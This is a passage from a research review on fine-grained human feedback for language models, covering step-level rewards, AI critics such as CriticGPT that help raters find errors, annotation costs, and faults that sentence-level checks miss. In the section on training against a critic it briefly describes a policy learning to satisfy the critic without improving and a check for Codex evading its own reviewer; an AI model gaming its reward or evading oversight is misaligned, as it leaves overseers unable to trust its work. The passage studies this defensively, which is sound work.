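Emadi (2026) considers outcomes that depend only on where a process ends up, in *The Critical Horizon*. If different early steps tend to lead to the same later situations, the outcome reveals less and less about them. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step, and the difference starts at $\Delta^2$. With $n$ outcomes, the learner can evaluate steps only up to about this distance from the end:

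$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the limit is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 and 32 steps if it is 0.7. Doubling the data adds only six or seven steps when $\eta$ is 0.9. Running many continuations from the same point helps less than their number suggests, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

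Emadi concludes that steps beyond the limit need their own labels. But a step whose effect is that hard to detect also has little influence on the result. With a million outcomes, it changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Labels for such steps matter mainly to someone who wants each step to be sound for its own sake.

These results seem to contradict each other, but they rest on different assumptions:

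| Result | Data | How the outcome depends on the steps | Extra data needed with outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Recorded runs with good coverage | Sum | At most a power of the length |
| Ren and Xie | Recorded runs with good coverage | Sum | About one factor of the length |
| Ren and Xie | Recorded runs with good coverage | Every step must succeed | Can double with each step |
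| Chen and colleagues | Exploration, low coverability | Sum | About one factor of the length |
| Chen and colleagues | Exploration, too many actions to try | Sum in which clues cancel | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Emadi | Recorded runs of one policy | Only the final situation counts | Exponential in the distance from the end |

A long answer in which each sentence has its own value most closely fits the case where the total value is a sum, so step labels should reduce the data needed but not be essential. The coverage problem with text makes this prediction less certain, and the theorems don't establish how an ordinary training algorithm will behave.

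### The same total, delivered sentence by sentence

In their experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without becoming toxic, using prompts known to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave each text a score $P$ from 0 to 1. One policy received $1 - P$ for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence equal to the change in toxicity:

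$$r_j = P(\text{first } j-1 \text{ sentences}) - P(\text{first } j \text{ sentences})$$

If the score goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 over three sentences, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so most of the penalty falls on the second sentence. These rewards add up to −0.6, while a single reward for the whole text would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two totals always differ by 1 because the intermediate scores cancel out. Without discounting, the same policy is therefore best under both schemes, and the sentence rewards only provide the information earlier.

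| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the worst score among four continuations, averaged over the prompts and over three training runs. It also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. This is good evidence that earlier rewards can help even when they don't change the total reward. The size of the gain is surprising, though, because the texts were at most 48 tokens long and the learner had to assign credit among only a few sentences. PPO can be sensitive to its settings, and settings that suit sentence rewards may not suit a single reward.

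These rewards also avoid the problem with the two report openings because the detector scores the whole text so far. If a harmless first sentence leads the model into a toxic second one, the total reward still includes the penalty, and PPO can assign part of it to the first sentence.

### Rewards for sections of a report

Xu and colleagues tested local rewards on much longer texts with SH-PRM, which trains a policy to write a report one section at a time. The policy sees the question, the outline and reference text for the earlier sections, and writes eight versions of the next section. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 for keeping to the section's title, coherence and relevance to the question, and the average is the reward. All eight versions follow the same text, so earlier sections can't affect the comparison. During this training, the policy never continues from a section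 it wrote, so it can't learn how that section affects later ones.

The table shows scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| One reward per document | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| SH-PRM (three scores per section) | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

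SH-PRM did best with all three models. But for the largest, the 32B model, giving a single score to each section instead of the whole document added only 0.45 points, while replacing that score with three criteria added 2.36. Dropping any one criterion lowered the model's result to between 35.03 and 36.36, about the same as with document rewards. The judge's criteria apparently mattered more for this model than the amount of text judged at once. The document rewards also came from a different prompt, which covered usability, relevance and fluency.

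A further test with Qwen3-8B better isolates the effect of location. Xu and colleagues got 35.61 when each section received its own score and 34.16 when every section received the sum of all the section scores. Noise is a plausible explanation for the difference, because each total includes the other sections' rewards. Xu and colleagues argue that noise can't explain it because the summed version used larger groups of samples, but larger groups don't remove those rewards from the totals. They also give no figures for the variation between training runs, so some of the 1.45-point gap could be luck.

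Gemini also graded the final reports, which might favour policies trained on its scores, but the order of the methods stayed the same when a Qwen model graded the 8B reports. Three human annotators preferred SH-PRM's reports to those from document rewards in only 56% of comparisons. This result also needs some caution, because the published average ranks for the three systems the annotators compared add up to 6.97, and strict rankings of three systems must add up to 6.

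Xu and colleagues also varied the number of segments for Qwen3-8B:

| Segments per report | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 |
| 4 | 35.64 |
| 6 | 36.95 |
| 8 | 33.20 |
| 10 | 33.58 |

Six segments beat both two and ten, and eight did slightly worse than a single reward for the document (33.42). Xu and colleagues suggest that large segments leave rewards too sparse, while small ones harm the document's coherence. This fits the example of the two openings, because as segments get smaller, more of a passage's consequences fall in later segments, where its own reward doesn't count them. The sudden drop between six and eight is harder to explain, and finding out whether six is the best number would take repeated training runs.

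## Can language models find the errors for human raters?

Local feedback depends on someone finding the errors, and even professional translators miss many on a first pass. A critic is a language model that searches an output for errors and comments on them. The rater can then start from a list of suspected errors, and checking a suspected error is often easier than finding it unaided.

### How a critic works

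A critic takes a question and an answer, quotes each passage that seems faulty, and explains what is wrong with it. For the Moon answer, it might quote "about 35 days" and comment that the cycle takes about 29.5 days. The rater keeps, edits or rejects each comment, adds any errors the critic missed, and then scores or ranks the answer.

Having a model quote the passage also helps to locate the error. When Almaghout and colleagues asked four models for the start and end position of each translation error, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the models had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

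Developers can also leave out the rater and turn the critic's findings directly into a reward. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that this calls for a different critic. In training, catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. But people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so the code reviewer they built at OpenAI makes only comments that are likely to be worth reading. They aim for comments with a high value of

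$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

For example, suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right.

### Helping people find flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate critiques of summaries written by people. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. A written comment can describe an omission like this even though the summary has no span to mark, and most of the model's critiques concerned missing content.

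Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, and some also saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for labellers without critiques, and gave those summaries a lower average rating (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

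The extra flaws might have been bad suggestions that labellers accepted. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted. Labellers found 45% of these flaws with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the labellers' critiques valid when the labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so help let labellers find more real flaws with almost no loss of accuracy. But even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found in the experiment were minor.

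### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it with RLHF in three stages:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it as if in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one catches the bug, misses other serious problems, or includes trivial or invented ones.
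3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trains the critic to score well.

The inserted bug gives contractors something definite to check. They agreed less when comparing critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT found that files in a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. It also criticized the code for opening files in read mode and ignoring other possible uses, which the task didn't call for.

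Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial and invented ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. The short one wins 1.2 to 0.9 with $\lambda = 0.1$, but the long one wins 1.9 to 1.6 with $\lambda = 0.3$. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting produces the best training data, because finding out would take a separate round of RLHF for each.

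They compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The code contained bugs that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them:

| First review | Second review | First preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Person | 62.8% |
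| Person with CriticGPT | Person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This appears to be the 60.4% in the table, which measures how often raters preferred the assisted review, not how many bugs it caught. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs than it did, though more than people working without it. They helped mainly by removing bad comments, since they often deleted comments but less often added any.

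CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, including answers that weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second rater substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for "flawless" answers reviewed without a critique. This comparison exaggerates CriticGPT's effect on raters, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

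Another experiment tested whether critiques help people make correct judgements. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques gave them no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique was not enough to check solutions that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find.

### Pre-filled error marks in translation

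A language model can mark errors in a translation before the human annotator starts. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this with Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors and then give an overall score. GEMBA, a GPT-4-based tool, marked the errors first, and professional translators corrected its marks before scoring.

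| | ESA without help | ESA with GEMBA's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one annotator's scores on two occasions | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per marked error fell mainly because there were more marks. GEMBA supplied 1.51 per segment, nearly as many as the final total.

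The better agreement on scores is more informative than agreement on the marks, because annotators entered the scores themselves. But seeing the same marks could still lead two people to give the same score, even if the marks are wrong.

### A hurried rater and a careful one

A critic's value depends on what the rater does with its marks. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports realistic error rates for a system that uses GPT-5.5 to mark errors in translations into Arabic dialects. In a preliminary test, the system missed 34% of the reference errors, and 52% of its marks matched no reference error.

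Suppose a critic with similar rates checks 1,000 sentences, of which 60 contain an error. It flags 40 of those 60 and 40 correct sentences. A hurried rater accepts every flag and adds none. A careful rater checks each flag, keeps 38 of the correct flags and 4 of the false ones, and finds half of the 20 errors the critic missed. Suppose also that without the critic, the hurried rater finds 20% of the errors, the careful rater finds 50%, and neither flags a correct sentence.

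| Rater | Real errors recorded | False errors recorded | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, alone | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Hurried, with critic | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Careful, alone | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Careful, with critic | 48 | 4 | 12 |

Both raters find more errors with the critic, but half of the hurried rater's marks are now false. A reward model trained on those marks would learn to penalize 40 correct sentences. Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because two hurried raters would copy the same marks from the critic and agree perfectly.

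False alarms matter more as the policy improves. If only 15 of the 1,000 sentences contain an error, the same critic finds 10 of those 15 but still flags about 42 correct sentences, so about four fifths of the hurried rater's marks are false.

### Do raters accept the marks too readily?

In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, when GEMBA had marked one error in a segment, annotators removed the mark 28% of the time, and they made about as many changes late in the task as at the beginning. The researchers also replaced part of some translations with random words and left the damage unmarked. Annotators who had GEMBA's marks highlighted the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without them. However, they gave the damaged version a lower score only 76% of the time, compared with 86%. The two groups were different people, so these differences may not be due to the marks.

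Some raters are much more trusting than others. When Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among existing ones, the median translator left 9% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 14% in English to German, but some left far more. Planting a few false marks in real work could identify such raters.

The design of the task also affects how much people defer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had assigned to tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for each label they rejected, which made rejecting a label more work than accepting it, they made fewer corrections and left more errors.

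A convincing explanation can make a wrong verdict harder to reject. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked facts with an AI assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the assistant got wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people using automated systems also overlook problems the systems fail to flag. Raters could avoid some of this by reading the output before the critic's comments, but they would lose some of the time the critic saves.

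### How well current models find errors

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic error marks with those of professional translators on 225 test questions that DeepL had translated from English into nine languages. Two marks matched if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one.

| System | Translators' errors found | F1 |
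|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 8% | 0.13 |

Judging from its figures, roughly three quarters of GPT-5.2's marks matched a translator's. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Newer models may do better. The test can't show how close GPT-5.2 came to human performance, because only one translator worked on each language. It also counts a real error as a false alarm if that translator missed it. This could happen often, since *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) found that models were stricter than human annotators and often more sensitive to subtle errors.

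The quality of the human work also matters. Popov and colleagues used marks from professionals who spent several minutes on each segment. Two automatic tools, one using GPT-4o, found 33% to 44% of the errors these professionals marked, while the ordinary WMT annotators found only 21%. Automatic marks can therefore improve on hasty human work but still miss most of the errors that careful experts find.

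Critics for code have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested reviewers on 1,800 code changes with bugs that people later confirmed and fixed. The best, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged into the project, and 64.2% of those found afterwards. A bug counted as caught if it appeared in the reviewer's first five comments, so false alarms in the other four didn't lower the score.

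Results are much lower on *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where the best systems found about a third of known defects. The two benchmarks use different bugs and systems, and two of the three reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't run code or use tools. Trębacz and colleagues found that seeing the whole codebase and running code helped a reviewer catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. Developers also need to measure missed errors as well as comment quality. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

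Like CriticGPT, the DeepSeekMath-V2 proof verifier invented flaws, and Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by grading the verifier's criticisms. Research reports are harder for a critic because they are long. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o made more mistakes on longer responses.

### Errors that critic and author share

A critic is least useful when it misses the same errors as the rater or the model that wrote the output. Suppose a critic misses a third of errors and a careful rater misses half. Together they miss only a sixth if their misses are independent, but a third if the rater misses everything the critic does. The code results suggest some overlap, since the best reviewer caught fewer of the bugs that people had missed before merging.

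The model that critiques an output is often the same one that wrote it. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, shares an underlying model with Codex, its code-writing agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's code led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. When the reviewer was given less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. This could be because the reviewer and Codex miss the same kinds of errors, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find.

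Using a critic from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. All four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested, each from a different developer, gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, both GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the annotators using its marks ranked GPT-4 as the best translator. Zouhar's team suggests using two different models to generate the marks.

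A model can also recognize that an answer is flawed without producing a useful critique. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries, judge whether they had flaws and describe the flaws. Its descriptions lagged behind its judgements, and larger models didn't clearly close the gap. McAleese and colleagues found that critics can also catch bugs that a detector misses. They trained a separate model to detect whether code contained an inserted bug. In the tenth of cases where it was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

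### Training a model against a critic

Training on a critic's findings removes the errors the critic detects and leaves the others. Suppose a policy makes 100 errors, half of one kind and half of another, and the critic catches 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or 45 in total. If training removes exactly those errors, it leaves 10 of the first kind and 45 of the second. The critic now catches 12.5 on average, a fall of 72%, but the true number of errors has fallen by only 45%. The critic's hit rate has dropped from 45% to 23%, although the critic hasn't changed.

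The same thing can happen more slowly when people make the final judgement but rely on the critic. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and a better policy, but didn't test this because of the cost. They warn that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which collecting more ratings wouldn't average out.

A policy can also learn to satisfy the critic without improving its work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the policy might become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. They therefore train the reviewer that people use separately from the checks used as rewards. To look for signs that Codex is learning to evade its own reviewer, they also compare how often the reviewer finds problems in Codex's code and in human code. So far, they judge it similarly effective on both. But the comparison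 covers only problems the reviewer can find, so people need to check some outputs without its help to detect the rest.

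## Does fine-grained annotation cost more, and does it pay?

Even with a critic's help, people still have to read the outputs, and most of the money goes on their time. The total depends on how long each item takes, how many usable labels it yields, how many labels the model needs, and how much it costs to design the scheme and train the annotators:

$$\text{cost} = F + \frac{t\,w}{u}\,n$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost, $t$ is the time per item in hours, $w$ is the hourly pay, $u$ is the number of usable labels per item, and $n$ is the number of labels needed. If an item takes six minutes at \$16.50 an hour and yields five usable labels, each label costs 33 cents. With \$1,000 of fixed costs, 10,000 labels cost \$4,300. Feedback that takes longer per item can therefore be cheaper overall if each item yields more labels or the model needs fewer of them.

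### Marking one answer or comparing four

Wu and colleagues had the same workers give both fine-grained feedback and pairwise preferences, and each kind took about six minutes and cost \$1.65 per question. For the fine-grained feedback, workers marked the errors in one answer, found the source sentences it should have used, and corrected it. For the preferences, they read four answers and compared all six pairs. Fine-grained feedback therefore took about four times as long per answer, although both tasks included reading the question and the source passages.

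| | Marking one answer | Comparing four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usable labels | 7.2 sentence and sub-sentence labels | 5.3 preferences (ties excluded) |
| Time per label | 50 seconds | 68 seconds |

Both counts overstate how much information the workers provided. Most good sentences got their label by default, because the worker left them unmarked without making a separate decision about each one. The six preferences also overlap, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with up to 6 bits for six independent choices.

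The experiment on long answers compared two datasets that cost about the same. Marking did more to reduce the faults it targeted, but its small lead in readers' overall preferences could have been due to chance.

### Is marking nearly free?

In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 455 seconds to mark spans in two responses, give reasons and choose the better response. Choosing without marking spans or giving reasons took 419 seconds, so the full task took only 9% longer. CH-Wang and colleagues think the difference is small because annotators have to read closely and work out their reasons even when they only choose.

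However, 36 seconds is hardly enough for the marking. An average pair had about ten marked spans and 40 ticked reasons, which would leave less than a second per tick. Marking probably replaced some of the time annotators would otherwise have spent deliberating. Alternatively, the two timings may have come from different people or from items of different difficulty.

Explaining a judgement can take much longer than making it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge an item and another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. Talking is slower than ticking boxes, but the relative increase in time also depends on the length of the original task. An extra 36 seconds adds 9% to a seven-minute task and 63% to a 57-second one. Marking should therefore add proportionally less time for long texts, which already take a long time to read. On short translation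 segments, MQM took 44% longer than the simpler ESA.

### Ten training pairs for the price of one

A plain preference gives one training pair. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their full task gives an average of 10.4, which includes the preference pair and one pair for each disliked span that a language model rewrites. Each of the two responses has an average of 4.7 such spans. The full task takes 44 seconds per pair, more than nine times as fast as collecting preferences alone. They didn't train on the preference and the rewrites together, and counting only the rewrites lowers the speedup to 8.7 times. They also caution against simply counting pairs.

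The extra pairs are worth less than their number suggests. They all come from one annotator's reading of the same two responses, and adjacent versions share most of their text. If $k$ pairs have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, the 4.7 pairs from one response are worth about 1.6. The method also assumes that every rewrite is an improvement, which a person never confirms.

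In the experiment, training on all 1,303 rewrites worked little better than training on 277 of them, so any advantage over ranked responses came mostly from the content of the pairs rather than their number. CH-Wang and colleagues instead attribute a rise in Elo rating from 1612 to 1634 to the 9% of extra time, but the model that scored 1612 was also trained on rewrites based on marked spans.

They suggest that marking one span per response might be enough, since the smaller set worked so well. But that set came from responses in which annotators had marked everything they wanted to. The closest test of marking one span is training only on the first edit to each response, and both people and the automatic judge rated the resulting model below the one trained on the 277 mixed edits. Marking the worst span instead of the first might work better.

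### Paying experts to check reasoning

Finding the first mistake in a proof takes about as long as judging the whole proof. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer to check, a person can call a solution correct only after reading every step and wrong only after finding a mistake. One decision can also produce several labels. Uesato and colleagues asked only where the first major mistake was, and got an average of 6.3 step labels from each solution.

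The public *PRM800K* data include how long each solution took to label. In the example on the project's page, a labeller spent 278 seconds on a competition problem before stopping at an error in the third step. This is a single record, so the average could be quite different.

Harder mathematics takes far longer to annotate. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees, to label every step of 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, together about 16 minutes per step. Annotators had to check that each theorem's conditions held and that phrases such as "the other case is similar" were justified.

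Automatic labels are also least reliable on such problems. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team scored 78.3 at finding the first error on PROCESSBENCH but 37.3 on these solutions. GPT-5, the best model Pandit and colleagues tested, scored 69.7, and newer models may well do better.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates that a person skilled in competition mathematics costs \$35 to \$60 an hour, and a graduate-level science expert about \$100. These estimates are for people who solve problems and don't come from a survey of annotators' pay.

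For agents, finding the mistake may be only a small part of the work. In *Memento No More* (2025), an expert needed about 5 minutes to find the mistake in a failed run, but 19 minutes in total to produce a hint for correcting it. The expert spent the rest of that time writing and testing the hint, and writing instructions for a language model to find the same mistake in other steps. Each hint dealt with a type of mistake, so 24 hints were enough to cover one benchmark, and they took 7.6 hours to produce.

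### Costs before the first label

Fine-grained feedback and preference judgments both need competent annotators. Wu and colleagues gave workers a five-question qualification test, which drew roughly 70 attempts. If each question took the usual six minutes, the attempts took about 35 hours in total, compared with about 284 hours for marking the training answers. The same workers then gave the preferences, so only part of the 35 hours should be attributed to fine-grained feedback.

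Developing a list of error types takes extra work. CH-Wang and colleagues based theirs on a pilot study of 100 responses, while their main dataset contained only 277. They expect that tutoring, therapy or code would need a new list.

Researchers also pay for labels they never use. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels but trained on about 800,000, after removing quality checks and solutions that labellers couldn't finish, so each label they used cost about a third more than each label they collected. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because of unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems.

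### What \$10,000 buys

The table applies these times and rates to a \$10,000 budget, excluding fixed costs and discarded work. It uses the hourly pay from Wu and colleagues for the responses in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, and the \$100 rate for Olympiad problems.

| Task | Time per item | Hourly pay | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare four short answers | 6 minutes | \$16.50 | 6,060 questions | 32,000 preferences |
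| Mark and correct one short answer | 6 minutes | \$16.50 | 6,060 answers | 44,000 segment labels |
| Compare two long responses | 419 seconds | \$16.50 | 5,200 pairs | 5,200 preferences |
| Mark and compare two long responses | 455 seconds | \$16.50 | 4,800 pairs | 45,000 disliked spans and 4,800 preferences |
| Label steps up to the first error, competition mathematics | 278 seconds | \$35–60 | 2,200–3,700 solutions | 23,000–39,000 step labels |
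| Label and review every step, Olympiad mathematics | 153 minutes | \$100 | 39 solutions | 365 step labels |

The price depends much more on the annotator's expertise and the difficulty of the text than on whether the feedback is fine-grained. Thirty-nine solutions could be part of a test set but would hardly be enough to train a reward model. At the rates in the table, labeling the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would have taken about 5,800 hours and cost \$200,000 to \$350,000, though the time per solution is a guess based on one record.

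For problems with a known answer, outcome labels are an alternative to step labels and cost almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues' results suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels work better as their number grows. A small budget for human step labels might therefore achieve no more than a program that checks answers. Rollout estimates are another cheap option.

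### Choosing what to label

Lightman and colleagues tested how much labelling they could save by favouring convincing wrong solutions, as they had when building PRM800K. A small model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. They filled 80% of the training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had a wrong final answer, and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. A large PRM, rather than people, labelled the solutions. They estimated that random selection would need 2.6 times as many labelled solutions for the same performance.

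The saving in human time could be smaller, because convincing mistakes take people longer to find. If finding each mistake takes twice as long, the gain falls from a factor of 2.6 to 1.3. The largest selected dataset also did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because its solutions were too similar.

The estimate also doesn't describe how people labelled PRM800K. They did so in ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds. When the researchers tried retraining in the smaller experiment, it was unstable and brought no improvement.

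This kind of selection needs a final answer to show which solutions are wrong, so it wouldn't work for an essay. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selects solutions by uncertainty instead. A group of PRMs scores each solution, and the method skips the solutions the PRMs are confident about. A language model labels the rest, but people could too.

### When finer labels gave worse models

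More detailed labels can also waste money. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated from 1 to 4. Some models predicted the average rating directly, while others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as brightness, distortion and whether the objects matched the prompt, and combined them into an overall score.

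The direct model predicted people's ratings better with the same number of images, and its advantage was larger for a fixed budget. Collins and colleagues assumed that each quality cost as much to label as an overall rating, which was too pessimistic. When people compared images, the eight judgements of image quality took 186 seconds in total, which is 3.5 times the 53 seconds for an overall judgement rather than eight times. But a lower labelling cost couldn't have changed the result for equal numbers of images.

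The result is limited evidence about human labels, because AI models scored the separate qualities. The combining step was also a simple weighted sum, which may not match how people judge an image. The direct model's lead also didn't result in better pictures. When each model chose from newly generated images, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the other model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

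Collins and colleagues then replaced people's ratings with an artificial rule that labeled each image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three qualities now beat the direct model. Adding other qualities helped little, and training only on qualities outside the rule made the model much worse.

Finer labels therefore helped when the researchers already knew what the overall judgement depended on. In practice, researchers could look for the qualities that best predict people's overall ratings, but they would first have to pay for some of those ratings.

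## What do judgements of parts miss?

Some faults belong to no single sentence or action, so even accurate labels for every part can miss them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a certain drug relieves back pain, and it answers:

1. In a trial of people with back pain, 60% of those who took the drug improved within a month.
2. Side effects were mild, and nobody left the trial because of them.
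3. A month's supply costs less than one session of physiotherapy.
4. Six in ten patients on the drug felt better after four weeks.
5. Most people who start taking it can therefore expect to improve within a month.

Suppose all five sentences are true, but 60% of the patients who took a dummy pill also improved. A rater who checks one sentence at a time could pass them all, yet the reader will think the drug works when the trial found no effect. Sentence 4 also repeats sentence 1, which a rater can notice only by reading both.

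Finding a contradiction requires comparing two passages. If a report says on page 2 that a bridge is 40 years old and on page 9 that it is 60, neither page looks wrong alone. A report can also spend most of its length on a side issue, or switch from a formal to a chatty tone, even though each section reads well on its own.

### True statements that mislead

The order of true statements can suggest a false cause. "The factory closed. Half the town moved away" implies that people left because of the closure, even if they left first. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested automatic evaluators on texts with true statements reordered in misleading ways. Methods that check one fact at a time scored below 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and so did language models that judged the whole text at once.

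The number of facts a text keeps is also a poor guide to whether it misleads. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), language models discussed sets of facts, and a judge then assessed whether the surviving facts would mislead a reader. Discussions that kept more facts were only somewhat less likely to produce misleading results (correlations of −0.26 and −0.31). Losing one caveat or piece of counterevidence could mislead readers even when many other facts remained.

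### Translations judged by sentence and by document

Judging larger units can change which output raters prefer. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare human translations of Chinese news with those of a machine whose developers had reported that it matched human translators. The raters saw either single sentences in random order or whole articles, which averaged eight sentences.

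When judging which translation better conveyed the meaning, raters preferred the machine translation in 50% of sentence comparisons but 37% of article comparisons. Excluding ties, they preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons and 104 of 178 article comparisons. Only the article result differed significantly from an even split.

In one article about an app, the human translator always used the name "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a similar case in which a machine used two names for one festival, including "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A rater who sees only the second sentence naming the festival, without the Chinese source, has little reason to object to it.

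The system in the 2018 study translated each sentence separately, so it could keep names consistent only by chance. The gap may be smaller for systems that read the whole document. Agreement between raters was also low (kappa 0.13 to 0.32). Whole-document ratings take more work per judgement, since a rater who reads eight sentences produces one judgement instead of eight.

### Gaps and contradictions in books and stories

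For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hired four proofreaders to read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books without the books. The proofreaders highlighted confusing passages and wrote questions such as "Who is this mysterious man?" Missing information about a person, event or motive made up around 60% of the 1,193 errors they marked. They could also link two spans that together caused a problem, for example when a summary described the same fundraising for a school roof twice.

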